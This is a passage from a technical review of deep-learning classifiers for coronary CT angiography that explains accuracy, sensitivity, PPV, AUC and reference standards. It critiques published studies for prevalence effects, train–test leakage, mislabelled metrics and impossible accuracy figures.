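# Deep-learning classifiers for coronary CT angiography: reported accuracy, external testing and clinical validation

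## Coronary CT angiography and the measures used to judge a classifier

Coronary CT angiography (CCTA) is a CT scan of the heart's arteries taken after an injection of contrast dye. The dye makes the blood appear bright, so the scan shows the open channel of each artery. It also shows plaque, a fatty or calcified deposit in the artery wall that may or may not narrow the channel. Doctors express a narrowing, or stenosis, as a percentage reduction in the artery's diameter and call it obstructive at 50% or more, although some studies use 70%.

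Reading scans by eye remains standard practice, according to Mihalcioiu, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Advanced quantitative CT for coronary artery disease*. Deep-learning classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled scans to classify new ones as diseased or healthy, narrowed or open, or by a grade in between. Their published accuracies range from about 60% to over 99%. Some of this variation has little to do with the networks, because studies also differ in the classification task, the reference test, whether results are counted by patient or by artery segment, and the proportion of patients with disease.

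### What the scan is for

The left main artery soon divides into the left anterior descending and circumflex arteries, and the right coronary artery runs separately. Most studies therefore count three vessels per patient, and many divide these into up to 18 segments in total.

Most people who have a CCTA have undiagnosed chest pain. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) recommends the scan for people with suspected chronic disease whose estimated likelihood of an obstructive stenosis is between 5% and 50%. *Coronary computed tomography angiography for clinical practice* (Yoshida, Tanabe and colleagues, 2024) reports that American and Japanese guidelines also give it their strongest recommendation for people with stable chest pain who are at intermediate to high risk. Emergency departments also use it when an electrocardiogram and blood tests do not establish the cause of acute chest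 pain.

At least half of the patients in the ESC's group should have no obstructive stenosis, and the scan's main purpose is to identify them. One meta-analysis that Yoshida and colleagues cite found that CT had a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases called diseased) of 97% and a specificity (the share of healthy cases called healthy) of 78%. A clear scan is therefore close to conclusive, while a positive one is a reason for another test. The alternative to CT is to put a catheter in the heart's arteries. In the DISCHARGE trial of 3,561 patients, major procedural complications occurred in 0.5% of those who had CT first and 1.9% of those who went straight to the catheter.

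Positive scans are less trustworthy partly because calcium "blooms", meaning it looks larger than it is and hides the channel beside it. Resolution is also a limit. Most CT scanners resolve only about half as much detail as a catheter film, so *Coronary Computer Tomography Angiography in 2021* advises reporting a stenosis as a range, not an exact percentage.

### Four questions for a classifier

Developers can train a classifier to detect any plaque, detect a stenosis of 50% or more, assign the patient a grade, or determine whether a narrowing limits blood flow. A good score on one of these tasks does not imply a good score on another.

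Plaque matters even without an obstructive stenosis, since heart attacks also happen in people who don't have one. The research model *CORA* (2026) detects calcified and non-calcified plaque separately. In 2,108 patients, its AUC was 0.93 for calcified plaque and 0.71 for non-calcified plaque. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Calcium appears bright on CT and non-calcified plaque does not, so a single figure for "plaque detection" would hide a difference in accuracy that buyers need to know about.

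For stenosis, the calculation is

diameter stenosis = (reference diameter − smallest diameter) ÷ reference diameter,

where the reference is the healthy artery just before and after the narrowing. The cut-off matters a good deal. Hassan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence of stenosis on coronary CTA*, tested AI-QCT, a commercial AI service from the company Cleerly that measures stenosis and plaque, in 70 ordinary patients. Sensitivity per patient was 86% at either cut-off, but specificity was 43% for a stenosis of 50% or more and 79% for 70% or more. It would be convenient if the higher cut-off were always the easier one. It isn't: a different commercial system, which Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Coronary stenosis assessment*, did worse at 70% (AUC 0.85) than at 50% (0.93).

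The standard scale for grading is CAD-RADS, which uses several grades rather than a yes or no. The worst narrowing normally determines the patient's grade. Cury, Leipsic and Abbara (2022), with a large expert panel, set out the current version in *CAD-RADS™ 2.0*, along with a suggested next step for patients with stable chest pain. Separate codes record the amount of plaque and, if tested, reduced blood flow.

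| Grade | Worst narrowing | Suggested further heart tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, and no plaque | None |
| 1 | 1–24%, or plaque without narrowing | None |
| 2 | 25–49% | None |
| 3 | 50–69% | Consider a test of blood flow |
| 4A | 70–99% in one or two vessels | Consider a catheter film or a test of blood flow |
| 4B | Left main 50% or more, or three vessels 70% or more | Catheter film |
| 5 | 100% | Consider a catheter film, or tests of flow or of surviving muscle |
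| N | Scan unreadable | Other tests may be needed |

Matching an expert's reading is much harder with six grades than with two. Verpalen, Coerkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Automated classification of coronary LEsions fRom coronary computed Tomography angiography scans*, tested the classifier CorEx-2.0 on 50 patients. It agreed with an expert on 94% of patients when the grades were grouped into 0–3 and 4–5. On the exact grade of each vessel, it agreed with the two experts 64% and 65% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on only 67.6% of vessels, so the classifier matched them almost as often as they matched each other.

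The width of a narrowed artery does not fully determine blood flow, because small vessels downstream can open up to compensate. Cardiologists measure a narrowing's effect on flow as fractional flow reserve (FFR). They give a drug that fully opens the small vessels, measure pressure through a catheter, and divide the mean pressure beyond the narrowing by the mean pressure before it. In an example from *Invasive coronary physiology*, pressures of 100 mm Hg before the narrowing and 70 mm Hg beyond it give an FFR of 0.70. Early studies used a threshold of 0.75, but current ones usually count an FFR of 0.80 or less as limiting flow.

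Many moderate narrowings do not limit blood flow. In *Invasive fractional-flow-reserve prediction by coronary CT angiography using artificial intelligence*, only 11 of 39 intermediate stenoses did. A deep-learning model built to predict limited flow identified 10 of those 11 and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 28. The degree of stenosis is a poor substitute for assessing flow. In *Diagnostic Performance of CT FFR With a New Parameter Optimized Computational Fluid Dynamics Algorithm*, a stenosis of 50% or more on CCTA identified 89% of the patients with limited flow, but its specificity was only 37%.

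### The tests that serve as the truth

Every accuracy figure compares the classifier with a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that researchers treat as the truth. For stenosis, this is usually invasive coronary angiography (ICA), catheter-based X-ray filming of the arteries. A cardiologist may judge the narrowing by eye, or software may trace the artery's edges and compute it, a method called quantitative coronary angiography (QCA). FFR is the usual reference for whether a narrowing restricts blood flow. Many studies use no catheter test and instead compare the classifier with radiologists' readings of the same CT scans. This comparison measures how well the classifier reproduces those readings, including any mistakes the radiologists share.

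The choice between QCA and visual reading as the reference can decide whether a classifier's result counts as correct, as one artery from Yu and colleagues shows. QCA measured a reference diameter of 2.6 mm and a smallest diameter of 1.0 mm, a stenosis of 62%. The AI system estimated 60%. Senior radiologists reading the CT estimated 80%, junior radiologists 85%, and cardiologists reading the catheter film 80%. With a cut-off of 70%, the AI result was correct when compared with QCA but wrong when compared with any of the visual estimates. Across the 368 patients, visual estimates from the catheter film averaged 5.8 percentage points higher than QCA. Two studies that both name "invasive angiography" as their reference may therefore have measured accuracy against different standards.

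### The accuracy measures

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have both CCTA and ICA, and a classifier is used to detect stenosis of 50% or more.

| | Stenosis on ICA | No stenosis on ICA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Classifier negative | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Five measures come straight from the table.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
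|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | (18 + 64) ÷ 100 | 82% |
| Sensitivity: share of diseased cases called diseased | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% |
| Specificity: share of healthy cases called healthy | 64 ÷ 80 | 80% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of positive results that are right | 18 ÷ 34 | 53% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV): share of negative results that are right | 64 ÷ 66 | 97% |

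Accuracy is the least informative of them. A program that called all 100 patients healthy would score 80% and find nobody.

Sensitivity uses only the diseased column and specificity only the healthy one, so in principle neither depends on prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease. PPV and NPV mix the columns and depend on it heavily:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

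NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

In a clinic where 60 of 100 patients have a stenosis, the same classifier still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, but its PPV rises from 53% to 87% and its NPV falls from 97% to 84%.

Real studies differ by more than this. ACCURACY, a trial of CCTA with human readers, had a prevalence of about 25%, and *The Big Picture*, a review of heart CT trials, gives its PPV as 64% and its NPV as 99%. In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested an AI system in 527 patients. *Application of artificial intelligence in non-invasive cardiovascular imaging for coronary artery disease* (Liu, Reis and colleagues, 2025) pooled that study with eight others. The system had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 55%, a PPV of 91% and an NPV of 52%, so nearly half of its negative results were wrong.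 These figures imply that about 84% of the patients had a stenosis.

Liu and colleagues conclude that current AI is better suited to ruling disease out than confirming it, based on a pooled per-patient sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 69%. The NPVs in their table range from 49% to 100%, but they come from studies of patients who had ICA, whom doctors mostly refer because they already suspect disease. NPV falls as disease becomes more common. At a prevalence of 20%, which is closer to that of an ordinary CCTA clinic, the pooled figures would give an NPV of about 98% and a PPV of about 43%. This supports the conclusion only if sensitivity and specificity stay about the same in such a clinic, which the calculation assumes and cannot test.

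Most classifiers produce a score, and patients who score above a chosen cut-off are classed as diseased. A lower cut-off finds more disease but raises more false alarms. CorEx-2.0 has a similar rule built in, reporting the more severe of two neighbouring grades when their probabilities are within 20 percentage points of each other. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. In the invented example, 20 diseased and 80 healthy patients make 1,600 pairs, so if the diseased patient scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a hospital runs a model at one cut-off, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that this cut-off is sensible. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore be reported alongside it.

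### Patients, vessels and segments

Researchers can fill in the 2×2 table with patients, with vessels or with segments. Yu and colleagues did all three for the same software and the same scans, with QCA as the reference and a cut-off of 50%. (The authors' affiliations include the software's maker, Shukun Technology.)

| Unit | Number | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Accuracy |
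|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 368 | 79.1% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 96.9% | 89.5% | 95.4% |
| Vessel | 1,104 | 40.9% | 94.3% | 94.6% | 92.5% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Segment | 4,899 | 11.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 88.4% | 99.1% | 97.8% |

A patient's result depends on the worst segment, which explains most of the difference between the per-segment and per-patient results. Each patient here has about 13 segments, and a false alarm in any of them turns a healthy patient into a false positive. If false alarms occurred independently in each segment at the measured rate of 1.6%, about 81% of healthy patients (0.984¹³) would have none. The measured per-patient specificity was higher, at 88.3%, so the false alarms must have been concentrated in certain patients. Sensitivity, by contrast, is higher per patient, because someone with three narrowings counts as found if the software detects one of them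 or even, in principle, if it flags the wrong artery.

Accuracy also depends on prevalence. Since 88.5% of the segments were healthy, a program that called every segment healthy would have had 88.5% accuracy. The 4,899 segments came from only 368 people, and segments from the same person share a scanner, a heart rate and a tendency to calcify, so the results are less certain than they would be with 4,899 independent segments.

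Accuracy also depends on the unit of analysis when humans read the scans. In *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography*, Paech and Weston (2011) found a sensitivity of 98.2% per patient, 94.9% per vessel and 91.3% per segment, with specificities of 81.6%, 89.5% and 94.0% respectively. They consider the per-patient figure the most important for care, because the patient-level result determines who goes on to ICA. The per-vessel figure helps the doctor who then has to treat an artery, and the per-segment figure mainly measures the technology's precision.

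### Internal, external and prospective tests

An internal test uses held-out patients from the same hospitals as the training data. *CORA* was trained for its plaque task on 2,220 patients from Northwestern Memorial Hospital and tested internally on another 555. Such a test can show that a model works on patients outside its training set, but not that it will work at other hospitals, because the scanners, scanning routine and kind of patient are the same as in training.

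An external test runs the unchanged model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. *CORA*'s developers tested it this way on 2,108 patients from eight other hospitals. Such a test exposes the model to dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. The model must stay unchanged because retraining it on the new hospital's scans, or resetting its cut-off to suit them, makes that hospital part of the training.

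Both kinds of test usually rely on stored scans that someone has selected. Verpalen and colleagues picked their 50 patients so that the grades would be fairly evenly spread. This is a sound way to study grading, but their PPV of 82% applies to that mix of grades and not to the patients of a real clinic. Yu and colleagues left out 26 patients whose images were too poor to read. Paech and Weston point out that such omissions tend to make a test look more accurate than it is. In practice, a patient with an unreadable scan will probably go on to ICA, just like one with a positive result.

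In a prospective study, researchers set the plan first and then enrol patients as they arrive. ACCURACY did this for human reading and did not exclude patients for a fast heart rate, high body weight or heavy coronary calcification. Such a study can show how well a classifier performs on typical patients, including those whose scans are hard to read. If doctors see its output for a randomly chosen group of patients, the study can also show whether the classifier changes treatment or health, which no test on stored scans can do. A prospective study at the hospital that trained the model is still an internal test, though, and gives little evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals.

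## How the 3D convolutional and ResNet classifiers work and what accuracy they report

A coronary artery is only a few millimetres wide, so it fills very little of a heart scan. *Developing a Deep-Learning-Based Coronary Artery Disease Detection Technique Using Computer Tomography Images* (Sait and Dutta, 2023) is based partly on a public collection of 1,000 scans, each containing 54 to 72 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Developers can extract the arteries and give the network only those, or give it the whole scan and train it to pick out the small part that matters.

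Most of the classifiers described here work on images of arteries that software has already extracted from the scan. *Automated coronary artery atherosclerosis detection and weakly supervised localization* (Candemir, White and colleagues, 2020) describes each step from the raw scan to the result. Its classifier was one of the first 3D convolutional networks for this task. Such a neural network slides small learned filters through a volume instead of a flat image. The 2020 scores are now out of date, but later classifiers still start from much the same kind of artery image.

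### From scan to straightened artery

The first step is to find each artery's centreline, the path down the middle of its channel. Candemir and colleagues used an existing program that starts with an average coronary tree. It aligns this tree with the heart's chambers and the openings where the arteries leave the aorta in the patient's scan, bends it to fit, and then searches for the best path through the area where each artery should be.

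The software then resamples the scan along that path to straighten the artery. The reformatted vessel image is, in this case, a long thin block of 21 × 21 × 350 voxels with the artery down the middle and a little surrounding tissue. It has 154,350 voxels, less than 0.3% of the number in a scan of 54 million. Mistakes at this stage affect the final result. For example, if the centreline stops short of a blockage, the image leaves it out and the network can't detect it.

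Next, the team limited the range of brightness. The scanner records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and they replaced each value I with

I′ = min(max(I, 800), 2,200),

so that anything below 800 became 800 and anything above 2,200 became 2,200. This discards differences among very dark voxels, such as those showing air in the lungs, and among very bright ones.

The network takes blocks of a fixed size, but arteries vary in length, so the team added empty slices to the end of each block until it matched the longest artery they had labelled. Stretching the shorter blocks would have distorted the outline of the vessel wall, which is one of the main signs of a narrowing.

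Finally, Candemir and colleagues made extra training examples by rotating each block around its centreline by a random angle, which changes the voxel values but not the diagnosis. Healthy arteries far outnumbered diseased ones, so they made more rotated copies of the diseased ones, giving about 4,000 training examples of each kind. But rotation adds no new patients or plaques, and they suggest that the network may have done better on healthy arteries because it saw a wider variety of real ones.

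### Inside the network

Each filter in the network is a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. At every position in the block, the network multiplies the 27 voxels under the cube by the 27 weights and adds up the results:

z(i, j, k) = b + Σ w(p, q, r) × v(i + p, j + q, k + r), with p, q and r each running from −1 to 1.

Here v is the brightness, w the weights and b a constant. The network replaces negative results with zero, which lets it represent more than weighted sums. One filter might respond to a bright spot beside the channel and another to a sudden change in width. These patterns emerge as training adjusts the weights, without anyone specifying them.

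The network has four such layers, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters. Each layer after the first combines the patterns found by the previous layer into more complex ones. After each layer, the network keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 × 2 group, which halves each dimension. If the convolutions preserve the size of the block, its cross-section shrinks from 21 × 21 to a single point and its length from 350 to 21. This leaves 21 positions along the artery with 256 numbers at each, and each position draws on a 46-voxel stretch of the original block. The last part of the network combines these 5,376 numbers into a probability that the artery is diseased.

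During training, the penalty for each artery is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce the average penalty.

The network could overfit, memorising its training examples and then doing badly on new ones. Its four convolutional layers alone have about 1.16 million adjustable numbers, while the whole dataset contained 641 diseased arteries. The team therefore switched off a random half of the neurons in one layer at each training step, penalised large weights, and stopped training when results on a separate validation group kept getting worse.

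### What an accuracy of 90.9% meant

The scans came from 493 patients at one hospital, the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, and were all made on Siemens scanners. One expert with 33 years of experience labelled every scan. Plaque was present in 247 patients and absent in 246.

Candemir and colleagues tested the network by five-fold cross-validation, a form of internal testing. They divided the patients into five groups, keeping all of a patient's arteries in the same group. They trained on three groups, used the fourth to decide when to stop training, and tested on the fifth. They rotated the groups so that each served once as the test group, and averaged the results. The AUC was 0.91. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, accuracy per artery or branch was 90.9%, sensitivity 68.9%, specificity 93.6%, PPV 58.8% and NPV 96.1%.

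Whether 90.9% is good depends on how many of the arteries were diseased. The other figures are enough to work this out. If p is the prevalence, then

accuracy = sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p)

0.909 = 0.689p + 0.936(1 − p)

p = 0.027 ÷ 0.247 = 0.11.

The same calculation from the PPV gives 0.12, a slightly different result because the published figures are averages over five tests. Calling every artery normal would therefore have been 88% or 89% accurate, only two or three percentage points below the network's accuracy.

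The network is still more useful than that comparison suggests. Out of 1,000 arteries with a disease prevalence of 11%, the always-normal program makes 110 errors by missing every diseased artery. The network finds 76 of those arteries and makes 91 errors, of which 34 are missed cases and 57 are false alarms. The accuracy figures don't reflect this benefit because accuracy weights missed cases and false alarms equally.

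Moving the cut-off makes the problem even clearer. The cut-off evidently applies to the network's score for "normal", since lowering it makes the network classify more arteries as normal.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.9% | 93.6% | 58.8% | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.3 | 65.8% | 95.4% | 66.9% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% | 97.7% | 80.5% | 94.7% | 93.1% |

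Accuracy is highest in the bottom row, even though the network misses 43% of diseased arteries there. The top row is the better choice for ruling out disease.

Candemir and colleagues argue that the high NPV could help doctors rule out disease in patients with acute chest pain. But the NPV, like the accuracy, should be compared with the share of all arteries that were free of plaque, which was 88% or 89%. Among arteries the network classified as normal, that share was 96.1%. This is a real gain, although much of the 96.1% comes from the low prevalence of plaque.

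These figures are also per artery, and false alarms add up over a whole patient, as they did over segments in Yu and colleagues' data. The 641 diseased arteries and a prevalence of 11% or 12% imply about 11 or 12 arteries and branches per patient. If false alarms occurred independently, fewer than half of healthy patients would have none (0.936¹² = 45%), although the true share is probably higher because false alarms cluster in some patients.

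An "artery" labeled as diseased may have no plaque of its own. *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in Exclusion of Coronary Atherosclerosis during CCTA Evaluation* (2020), a study of emergency patients, illustrates this with a plaque near the start of the left anterior descending artery. The rest of that artery and its first side branch have no plaque, but both get the label "plaque" because the path to them runs through the diseased part. With such labels, one plaque can produce several diseased "arteries", and detecting it once may count as several correct results.

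It is also unclear how much the third dimension helped. Members of the same group had earlier flattened each artery into a set of 2D views, which let them start with a network already trained on 1.2 million everyday photographs. That version had an AUC of 0.93, slightly above the 3D network's 0.91. Flattening loses information, but Candemir and colleagues knew of no suitable pretrained network for 3D images, so they had to start from random weights. They attributed the lower score to a shortage of data.

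### Residual blocks and whole-scan classifiers

Deeper networks can learn more complex patterns, but they used to be hard to train. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He and colleagues found that adding layers to an already deep network could make it worse even on its own training images. This was surprising because the extra layers could in principle have done no harm by passing their input along unchanged, but ordinary layers have trouble learning to do that.

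Their solution was the residual block, which adds its input to its output:

y = F(x) + x.

Here x is the block's input, F is a short series of convolutional layers, and y is the block's output. The layers only have to learn a correction to x. If no correction is needed, they can learn to output zero, and the block passes x through unchanged.

The addition also helps training. The signal used to adjust each layer travels backwards from the output, and every layer multiplies it by some factor. If 20 ordinary layers each shrink the signal by a fifth, about 1% of it reaches the first layer (0.8²⁰ = 0.012). In a residual block the factor is F′(x) + 1 instead of F′(x), and the added 1 gives the signal a direct path back. A ResNet is a network made of such blocks, and ResNet-50 is a common version with 50 layers. A 3D ResNet replaces the flat 3 × 3 filters with 3 × 3 × 3 ones, which triples the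 number of weights in each.

Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *A 3D deep learning classifier and its explainability when assessing coronary artery disease*, applied a 3D ResNet-50 to the whole scan without tracing centrelines or straightening arteries, so a badly traced artery cannot spoil the result. But the network gets only one label, "normal" or "diseased", for each scan and has to learn from that label alone which voxels matter. It may also learn from something outside the arteries that happens to accompany disease.

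The first version of the paper reports a 23.65% improvement over a 2D ResNet-50, and the second reports a 21.43% improvement over earlier models. These percentages are improvements, not accuracies. A relative improvement of 21.43% could be a rise from 70% to 85% or from 56% to 68%, whereas an improvement of 21.43 percentage points would raise an accuracy of 70% to 91.43%. The comparison also changed between versions, so the lower second figure does not mean that the model got worse.

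### A network that graded patients from a mosaic

Muscogiuri, Chiesa and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of a deep learning algorithm for the evaluation of CAD-RADS classification*, also did not use centrelines, but their network was 2D. They took 121 slices from each scan, arranged them in an 11 × 11 mosaic, and resized the result to 512 × 512 pixels. If that is the size of the whole mosaic, as seems likely, each slice is about 46 pixels across. A slice showing 20 cm of the chest would then have pixels more than 4 mm wide, wider than many coronary arteries. *Beyond plaque segmentation* (2025) says the compression loses important detail and that the results may be too high because the study did not clearly keep training and test patients separate.

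The 288 patients came from one hospital in Milan. The team chose 50 for each CAD-RADS grade from 0 to 4 and 38 for grade 5. Pairs of doctors assigned the grades. The team excluded patients with atrial fibrillation, severe obesity or a heart rate that stayed at 80 beats per minute or above despite medication, who are often harder to scan.

The network's accuracy was 60% for sorting patients into three groups (grades 0, 1–2 and 3–5), 86% for separating grade 0 from all other grades, and 71% for separating grades 0–2 from grades 3–5. The paper reports a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 91% for the second task, which seems to mean that the network misses about a third of diseased patients.

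These figures seem to use "positive" to mean healthy, because the counts behind them include 53 "positive" and 231 "negative" patients, and only about 50 patients in the study were healthy while nearly 240 had disease. If so, the network detected 91% of patients with disease and correctly cleared 66% of those without it. Its 86% accuracy is only five percentage points higher than the 81% a program would have scored by calling everyone diseased.

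The same reversal seems to affect the third task, where correcting it makes the result worse. The paper gives a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 58%. The counts fit the group sizes better if "positive" means grades 0–2, in which case the network found only 77 of 132 patients with a stenosis of 50% or more, a sensitivity of 58%. A separate analysis in the paper supports this reading, because the network was more likely to fail when such a stenosis was present. That sensitivity would be too low for a test meant to rule out obstructive disease.

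### Later classifiers

*Automatic coronary artery segmentation and diagnosis of stenosis by deep learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses two networks in sequence. The first, a U-Net, marks which voxels belong to the coronary arteries. The second, 3DNet, uses the resulting artery tree and the patient's clinical information to predict whether there is a stenosis of 50% or more.

The first network had a Dice score of 0.771, where 1 is a perfect match. The score is twice the number of voxels shared by the network's outline and the human one, divided by the total number in both outlines. The second network had an accuracy of 75.0% and an AUC of 0.737. The two networks' results are probably related, because if the first draws an artery too thin or broken off, the second can misclassify it as narrowed or blocked. The second network also uses clinical information, so its results are hard to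 compare with those of classifiers that use images alone.

A Swedish study, *End-to-end deep-learning model for the detection of coronary artery stenosis* (2025), avoided the segmentation step by using reformatted images that radiologists had already made during routine care. Its database held 6,293 scans from the region of Västra Götaland, but only about 900 patients, or 14%, had such images. The main analysis used those with a standard set of 36 views, which left 279 left anterior descending arteries, 259 right coronary arteries and 253 circumflex arteries.

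The researchers adapted networks, including ResNets, that had been pretrained on other images. EfficientNet, a later design that scales a network's depth, width and image resolution together, did better than ResNet on every artery. For a stenosis of 50% or more, the best models had AUCs of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 for the three arteries respectively. The circumflex figure of 0.88 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98) because few circumflex arteries were diseased.

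For the right coronary artery, the model had an AUC of 0.92 for stenoses of 50% or more. With a predicted probability of 50% as the cut-off, however, it detected only 53% of them. For stenoses of 70% or more, the AUC was also 0.92 and sensitivity was 44%. The model would detect more stenoses with a lower cut-off, but choosing one from the predicted probabilities would be difficult because they were poorly calibrated for this artery, meaning that they did not match observed frequencies well. Calibration was good for the left anterior descending artery.

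The 900 patients may also differ from the rest, because radiologists made these images when they saw a need for them. The sample may therefore contain more diseased or hard-to-read arteries. The paper predicts better performance once the models are trained on all the scans. That is plausible, but the wider group may have a different mix of cases, and the models have not yet been tested on outside patients.

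### The highest figures

The most accurate classifiers in this group use data from the same source. Demirer, Gupta and colleagues (2019) released artery images from 500 patients in *Image dataset for a CNN algorithm development to detect coronary atherosclerosis*. All six contributors also worked on the Candemir study. Each image shows 18 views of a straightened artery, stacked vertically. The dataset is already split by patient, with 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

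Sait and Dutta used this dataset and the public collection of 1,000 scans. They sharpened the images, extracted features with YOLOv7 (a network that normally locates objects in photographs), and passed these to UNet++, a variant of the U-Net. They used an automatic search to choose the settings. They report accuracies of 99.4% on the first dataset and 99.5% on the second.

The reported 99.4% and 99.5% cannot be right as ordinary accuracies. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of diseased and healthy cases that a classifier gets right, so it must lie between those two shares. Sait and Dutta give the shares as 98.6% and 98.7% on the first dataset, both below the reported 99.4%, and as 98.6% and 99.3% on the second, both below the reported 99.5%. The reported accuracies also fall outside the paper's own confidence intervals, 98.64–98.72% and 97.41–97.49%.

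An accuracy of 98.6% would still be extraordinary, and there are reasons to doubt that figure too. Sait and Dutta describe the first dataset as 2,364 images, exactly the size of the training portion released by Demirer and colleagues. That portion contains six versions of each of 394 artery images, so versions of the same artery could end up on both sides of a random 70/30 split. The second dataset's creators built it for outlining arteries, not for diagnosing disease. Sait and Dutta count 503 of its patients as diseased but do not say who made those diagnoses.

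*Coronary artery disease classification using ConvMixer based classifier from CT angiography images* (Rajeev and Natarajan, 2025) used 5,959 images from the same 500 patients. ConvMixer cuts an image into small patches, then alternates between convolutions that combine neighbouring patches within a single feature map and convolutions that combine the maps at a single position. Like a ResNet, it has connections that carry a layer's input past the layer.

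The plain ConvMixer classified 94.6% of 596 test images correctly. Smoothing the images with a median filter first reduced accuracy to 88.9%, while sharpening the edges of shapes instead raised it to 96.3%, ten more correct images than the plain model. Rajeev and Natarajan assigned images to the training and test sets at random, so images from one patient could appear in both.

The reported sensitivity of 94.4% and specificity of 99.2% may also be mislabelled. All three versions were presumably tested on the same 596 images, so the number in each class should not change, but the reported sensitivities imply 335, 345 and 357 positive images. The numbers agree only if the figures listed as "precision" are the share of one class that the model classified correctly. That class would have 339 images, or 57% of the total, which matches the share of healthy images in the dataset. If so, the best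 version correctly classified 337 of 339 healthy images and 237 of 257 diseased ones, for a sensitivity of about 92%.

The paper also lists an accuracy of 94% for a ResNet-50, with a precision of 84% and a sensitivity of 85%. These three figures are consistent only if about 19% of the test images were positive. Both classes make up much more than 19% of this dataset, so the 94% is not a reliable measure of a ResNet's accuracy.

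### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Where the class sizes are known, the last column of the table gives the accuracy of a program that always chooses the more common class.

| Study | Task | Patients | Unit | Type of test | Result | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candemir and colleagues | Any plaque | 493 | Artery or branch | Internal, one hospital, five-fold | 90.9% | 88–89% |
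| Muscogiuri and colleagues | Grade 0, 1–2 or 3–5 | 288 | Patient | Internal, one hospital, five-fold | 60% | 48% |
| Muscogiuri and colleagues | Grade 0 or 1–5 | 288 | Patient | Internal, one hospital, five-fold | 86% | 81% |
| Muscogiuri and colleagues | Grade 0–2 or 3–5 | 288 | Patient | Internal, one hospital, five-fold | 71% | 54% |
| Li and colleagues | Stenosis of 50% or more | 443 | Whole artery tree | Internal, one hospital | 75.0% | – |
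| Swedish study | Stenosis of 50% or more | About 900 | Artery | Internal, one region, five-fold | AUC 0.88–0.95 | – |
| Sait and Dutta | Disease or none | 500 and 1,000 | Image | Internal, 70/30 split | 99.4% and 99.5% | 50% |
| Rajeev and Natarajan | Disease or none | 500 | Image | Internal, random split by image | 96.3% | 57% |

Even within one study, ranking tasks by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by improvement over always choosing the most common answer. Muscogiuri and colleagues' network was 86% accurate at separating grade 0 from the rest and 71% accurate at separating grades 0–2 from 3–5. Compared with always choosing the most common answer, it reduced errors by 26% on the first task (from 53 to 39) and by 38% on the second (from 132 to 82).

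Subtracting the last column from the result does not produce a fair ranking either, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Non-calcified plaque is harder to detect than calcified plaque, as *CORA*'s results showed, and distinguishing a 45% stenosis from a 55% one is harder than distinguishing a healthy artery from a blocked one. The same network will score lower on a dataset with many borderline cases. The reference standard also varies. Candemir and colleagues relied on one expert, Muscogiuri and colleagues on pairs of readers, and the Swedish researchers on radiologists' written reports, and none of the three used catheter angiography.

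The results for Sait and Dutta's model and the ConvMixer are not directly comparable, even though both studies used the same dataset. Demirer and colleagues had already divided the patients into training and test sets, but both teams used their own division instead. Their test sets therefore contain different images and different numbers of versions of each artery.

Researchers often ignore all this when they compare models in tables. In 2018, Zreik and colleagues published a network that examined an artery in small cubes to identify plaque type and detect stenosis, among other tasks. The Swedish paper gives the network's accuracy for significant stenosis as 94% per segment, 93% per artery and 85% per patient. Rajeev and Natarajan list the same network at 77%, without naming the task, and count it among the models that theirs surpasses. Zreik's network could therefore rank near the top or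 the bottom of a comparison, depending on which paper's figure is used.

Systematic reviews can repeat such figures. Alshdaifat, Balachandran and Hunaiti (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Coronary Artery Disease Prediction Using ECG and CCTA*, found a high risk of bias in 10 of their 11 studies and warn against comparing studies head-to-head. Their table nevertheless lists Sait and Dutta's accuracy as 99.4% and both sensitivity and specificity as 98.7%, which is arithmetically impossible. Of the five CCTA studies in the review, Sait and Dutta's has the highest AUC, 0.97, from an internal test. The only two studies with external tests, one of which tested a dual-head ResNet, have AUCs of 0.77 and 0.87.

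## How to check the test set and the reference standard

Readers can catch an impossible accuracy figure by doing the arithmetic, but most faults in a test don't show in the results, so readers have to look for them in the methods section. They need to know how the researchers split the images, which scans they excluded, how they selected patients, whether a person helped the software, and what they counted as the right answer.

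### Leakage between training and test images

Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. It happens easily in CCTA research because each patient has many images, and splitting the images at random puts the same patients in both the training and test sets.

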